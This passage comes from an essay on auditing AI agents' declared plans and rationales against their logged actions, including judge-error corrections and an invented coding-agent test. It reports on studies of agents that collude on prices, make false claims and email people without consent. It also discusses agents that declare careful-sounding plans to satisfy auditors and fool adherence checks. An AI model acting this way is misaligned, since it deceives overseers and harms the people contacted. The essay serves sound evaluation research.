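*TRACE*, a proposal by Chang and Chang (July 2026), would record more than plans and actions. Its standard format covers what an agent claimed, the evidence and reasons it gave, the tests the claim passed or failed, and the verdict. Its main rule is that nothing lasting may change without such a record, so an agent couldn't save a memory or get approval for a plan until the software had written one.

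Chang and Chang illustrate this with a flood rescue. A prediction program predicts with high confidence that a plan will work, but its own scores show that the prediction has little basis. The system holds the plan back, sends a drone to look, and adds a revised claim to the record without erasing the first. They compare the record to a flight recorder, which lets investigators work out what happened but doesn't fly the aircraft.

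The flood rescue is only an illustration, and Chang and Chang report no experiment. They say that TRACE's scores measure compliance with a declared policy, not the quality of the reasoning. Recording the model's stated reasons allows someone to challenge them later, but it doesn't make them true.

A record can also contain wrong numbers. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that compares scores with fixed thresholds to decide which model or tool should handle a request. One score estimates whether the request is a jailbreak, an attempt to get a model to ignore its safety rules. The software records the scores and the branch it took. Chen and colleagues write that this audit trace "validates the *decision*, not the *signal accuracy*." If the software gives a real jailbreak a score of 0.05, for example, it lets the request through,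 and the record shows no sign of the mistake.

These records explain the software's decisions because the same source code produces both the decision rule and the record, so the record can't describe a rule that the software didn't use. A language model's rationale has no such guaranteed link to its action, so an audit file that contains both records and rationales should keep them separate.

### The comparison with preregistration

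Scientists have a similar practice called *preregistration*. Before collecting data, researchers file a dated plan that states their hypothesis, the number of participants and the analysis they will run. Suppose a psychologist registers a study of memory in 100 people, then publishes a study of attention in 140. Anyone who compares the two can see that she departed from her plan, but the plan can't show why. She may have kept adding people until a result looked significant, or found that her memory test was faulty. Even if she explains the change in her paper, readers need other evidence to judge that explanation.

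Following the plan also shows little about motives. A researcher can follow a registered analysis exactly and still hope to please a sponsor. Registration is also much less useful if she had already seen the data, just as "I'll run the tests" is no commitment if the agent has already run them.

The comparison has a limit, because a plan in a model's input can steer the model. An evaluator who wants to know how well the plan predicts the actions without that influence could save a copy of the plan and delete it from the input. The results would describe an agent working without its plan, and the evaluator should say so in the report.

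### What the evidence supports

The table takes the five questions about "I'll run the tests" in turn. The numbers in it are invented.

| Question | Evidence needed | A sentence it supports | A sentence it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model say it? | A stored copy, dated before the action | "Before its first edit, the agent wrote that it would run the tests." | "The agent had made up its mind to run the tests." |
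| Did the model do it? | The action log and a matching rule fixed in advance | "The agent ran the full test suite after its last edit." | "The agent ran the tests because it had said it would." |
| Does the statement predict other cases? | Counts over many tasks, including new kinds | "On these kinds of task, a test run followed the statement 90% of the time." | "The agent knows what it is going to do." |
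| Did the plan cause the action? | An intervention test with a comparison group | "Changing the step to 'skip the tests' cut test runs from 90% to 20%." | "The agent ran the tests for the reason it gave." |
| Does the account leave out other causes? | Tests that vary things the account doesn't mention | "The account omits the standing instruction, which also affected the test runs." | "The agent has told us everything that influenced it." |

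An evaluator doesn't have to answer the questions in order. A company that only wants to know how often to expect a test run can count cases without asking what causes them. An evaluator who has shown that editing the plan changes the action still can't say how often the agent follows its plan in ordinary use.

Some common words blur these distinctions, so a report that uses them should define them. "The agent kept its word" sounds like a statement about actions, but it also suggests that the agent acted because of its promise. "Intended" can mean that the agent wrote a plan, which an evaluator can confirm from a stored copy. Ward and colleagues use it to mean that the agent would have acted differently if the outcome had already been guaranteed. Showing that requires an intervention test. In the games with private plans, "premeditated" described only what the players had written.

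### An invented evaluation

Suppose a coding agent declares a strategy before each repair, either "test first", which means running the tests before editing anything, or "patch first", which means editing before running the tests. A run in which the agent never runs the tests fits neither label. A model judge reads the logs of 200 runs and marks 160 (80%) as following the declared strategy.

People then check a sample of the logs by hand. They find that the judge correctly passes 95% of the runs that followed the strategy (its *sensitivity*) and correctly fails 70% of the runs that didn't (its *specificity*). So it wrongly passes the other 30% of failures, perhaps because, like the lenient judge of the SWE-chat reports, it accepts a text search as a test run. If the true rate of adherence is $r$, the judge should pass a share $q$ of all runs, where

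$$q = 0.95\,r + 0.30\,(1 - r).$$

Solving for $r$ gives the corrected rate:

$$r = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.80 + 0.70 - 1}{0.95 + 0.70 - 1} \approx 0.77.$$

That is about 154 of the 200 runs. The judge would pass about 146 of these and wrongly pass 14 of the other 46, for a total of 160 passes. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

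The correction is small because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel, but the result is still uncertain. With 200 runs, chance alone gives a 95% range of about 68% to 85%. The judge's error rates are also estimates, and if its specificity were really 0.50, the corrected rate would be 67%.

To find out whether the label affects the agent, the evaluator does 100 further runs in which software swaps the label just after the agent declares it, so "test first" becomes "patch first" and vice versa. In another 100 runs on similar tasks, the software doesn't change the label. People score these logs by hand, because the model judge would pass about 30% of the runs that didn't fit the new label, too many for this comparison. The agent's actions fit the new label in 35 of the 100 swapped runs. In 10 of the 100 runs without a swap, its actions fit the label it hadn't declared.

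The evaluator could write:

> On tasks like these, the agent carried out its declared strategy in about 77% of runs. Swapping the label raised the share of runs that fit the other strategy from 10% to 35%, so the label influences what the agent does.

The results don't support the claim that the agent follows its declared strategy because it declared it. If the label alone determined the agent's actions, they should have matched the new label in about 77% of the swapped runs, but they matched in only 35%. Something else, such as the task itself, probably explains much of the agreement between labels and actions. But the swap could understate the label's influence if the agent's input still contained its earlier reasoning for the original strategy, so the evaluator should report whether the software edited that reasoning too.

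None of these runs tests why the agent chose a strategy. If the agent had written that it would test first because the fault was hard to reproduce, an evaluator would need a separate intervention to check that reason.

In practice, judge error can have a much larger effect. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 emails between AI agents running competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. They classified 12.58% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. Measured against one person's labels for 50 emails, their main judge had a sensitivity of 0.571 and a specificity of 0.977. From these values, the formula gives a corrected rate of about 19%.

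That correction is very uncertain. The published figures imply that the human labeller marked only 7 of the 50 emails as misaligned, and that the judge caught 4 of them. If it had caught 3, the corrected rate would be about 25%, and if it had caught 5, about 15%. The 12.58% also includes emails added by a separate fact-checking stage, so the judge's error rates don't fully apply to it. The labeller also wrote the definitions, and Li and colleagues treat the comparison as a check on whether the judge applied them consistently. With so few examples, it is better to report the raw rate alongside a range of corrected ones.

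### How published studies word their claims

Voroshilov collected 108 passages in which the agent argued against widening its list of recipients. In one, it wrote that the size of the database was irrelevant and that only eligibility mattered. Voroshilov treats these passages as behaviour and bases the study's claims on logged actions, noting that the quotations don't show that the agent complied because of the reasons it gave.

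The experiment supports a causal claim about the instructions, because Voroshilov changed them and kept the rest of the set-up the same. Under six messages of pressure, the agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs with the specific instructions and 13 of 15 with the vague ones. The abstract makes the difference look larger by giving the first figure as 2 of 15, which comes from runs with only three messages.

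Even a plain claim about what the agent did needs checking. According to the abstract, 94% of the 220 people contacted in the worst run had no demonstrable marketing consent, but in the results section the number is 131, or 60%. The 94% is probably the share who failed at least one of the three conditions, since 206 of the 220 were outside the eligible group of 14. The difference matters because the law Voroshilov cites makes it a crime to use personal data for marketing without consent.

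Voroshilov also claims that the agent gave up whichever condition was "cheapest in candidate volume" and that regulatory weight played no part. The printed figures fit this poorly. With one set of contacts, dropping the investor condition would have expanded the pool from 14 people to 94, and dropping the consent condition would have expanded it to 140, yet the agent dropped the investor condition. With another set, where dropping the investor condition would have produced a pool of only 19, it dropped the consent condition in all 15 runs. These results show that the agent's choice depended on the contacts available, but not that the legal importance of consent had no influence.

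In *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026) had models judge whether answers from real courtroom cross-examinations helped or hurt the witness's side. In one case, an expert witness admitted that a court had once rejected a line of testimony connected to his own. In its reasoning, a model first classed the answer as harmful, then wavered before settling on helpful. In several other cases, the reasoning focused mainly on whether the witness had agreed or disagreed with the question.

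Zheng and colleagues offer one plausible interpretation, that the models based their judgements only on agreement or disagreement, but do not claim it is correct. They treat the models' reasoning as additional behaviour. To find the cause, they suggest changing one feature at a time, such as whether the witness says yes or no, and checking whether the judgement changes.

The abstract goes further, saying that reasoning ability largely hurts performance by introducing "overcomplication and internal confusion". The written reasoning was confused, but that doesn't show what happened inside the models. Most of the pairs also differ in more than whether the model reasons, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash appears as the same model with reasoning switched on and off. It would be safer to say that the reasoning models in these pairs generally agreed less with people about which answers were harmful.

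The wording also shifts within *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026). Xie and colleagues tested 11 models and 50 people on 24 games that mix cooperation with competition, and scored what each player "does, thinks, and says". A judge model scored the thinking by reading each player's written rationales. The abstract refers to models' "internal deliberation" and to "latent opportunistic reasoning" behind cooperative behaviour. But the paper later explains that the thinking score measures the quality and consistency of stated reasoning, and that a rationale may not reflect the model's computation.

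An evaluator can report how a judge rated a model's written rationales without claiming that they show the model's thinking. In the hardest group of games, the judge gave DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 94 for its rationales and 58 for its messages to other players, and gave GPT-5.1 86 and 84. The evaluator can say that the judge rated DeepSeek's rationales far above its messages, and rated GPT-5.1's about equally. Saying that DeepSeek thinks well but fails to communicate its thoughts assumes that the rationales were its thoughts.

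Li and colleagues used another judge to look for intent in summaries of the vending agents' reasoning. Of 218 misaligned emails with an available summary, the judge found explicit confirmation of misaligned intent for 33, most of them about collusion. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it would contact a competitor about coordinating prices, then sent an email proposing specific prices. The claim "The agent wrote that it would raise price coordination, and then did" is well supported because both texts survive and their order is known. An evaluator may reasonably shorten this to "confirmed intent" if the phrase means only that.

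The judge found no such confirmation for any of the 131 emails whose misalignment was a false factual claim. Many of these claims were about payments, which the agent could check in its bank record. In 73% of those cases, it had read the record within the previous simulated day. An agent could write the same email whether it had misread the record or was lying, so an evaluator may call the claims false but not dishonest. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that intent is "neither established nor excluded".

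Li and colleagues are less cautious about 69 other emails, which they call "direct evidence" that agents can form deceptive intent. These emails had passed the first two checks, but the judge read the reasoning that came with them as knowing misrepresentation. The count depends on the judge, and two replacement judges found 91 and 131 such emails. It would be more cautious to say that one judge found 69 emails whose reasoning summaries appeared to describe a deception that the emails didn't reveal.

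### Whether this much caution makes self-reports useless

A model's account is worth collecting even if an evaluator can't treat it as an explanation. Xie and colleagues argue that it is worth flagging a model that says it will cooperate and then defects, even if its rationale is only a partial guide to its computation. Similarly, a financial auditor can establish that a payment broke the company's rules without knowing why the clerk made it.

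Evaluators can also use self-reports to decide what to check. A reviewer could compare the 69 emails with the simulation's own records, but would have had little reason to pick them out without the reasoning summaries. A reviewer who follows a wrong lead loses some time, but a wrong explanation can do more harm, because a developer who believes it may fix the wrong thing.

When the remedy depends on the cause, an evaluator's caution about the cause can leave the developer unsure what to fix. Suppose the coding agent skipped its planned tests. If the plan was no longer in its input, the developer should keep it there. If training had rewarded the agent for finishing quickly, repeating the plan might do little. The action log could look the same in both cases, so the developer would need intervention tests to tell them apart. These take many runs and may be impossible if nobody can reproduce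 the incident. In that case, the report should say that the cause is unknown, however convincing the agent's own account sounds.

### Whether models will declare what auditors want

Developers and auditors could also trust declared strategies too much. If training rewards careful-sounding declarations, models will probably make more of them, whether or not they act more carefully. The agents that Kang and colleagues studied expressed strong commitment in every run, including those in which they later broke the policy. If training instead rewards models for following their declared plans, a model can earn the reward by declaring plans that are almost impossible to break.

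An agent may declare "test first" to please an auditor. This is a serious problem for an audit that checks only what the model said, but comparing the declaration with the log helps a good deal. If the agent then edits without testing, the mismatch is recorded. If it does test first, the auditor has the behaviour they wanted, whatever the reason for the declaration.

Labels that are easy to satisfy are harder to detect. Suppose an agent tests first in 80% of runs, regardless of the task, and always declares "test first". It scores 80% for adherence, but the label doesn't help predict which runs will be the exceptions. Shuffling the labels among the tasks, as Oota and colleagues did, would expose this, because the score would stay at 80%. Requiring the agent to name the files it will edit and the commands it will run also makes an uninformative plan harder to write.

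The evaluator also has to log the part of the work where the harm could occur. In Voroshilov's simulation, every email contained correct figures and a suitable closing. The fault was in the choice of recipients, so a compliance officer who read only the emails would have missed it. An agent that declared "send accurate quarterly updates" could have done exactly that while writing to people who had never agreed to hear from the firm.
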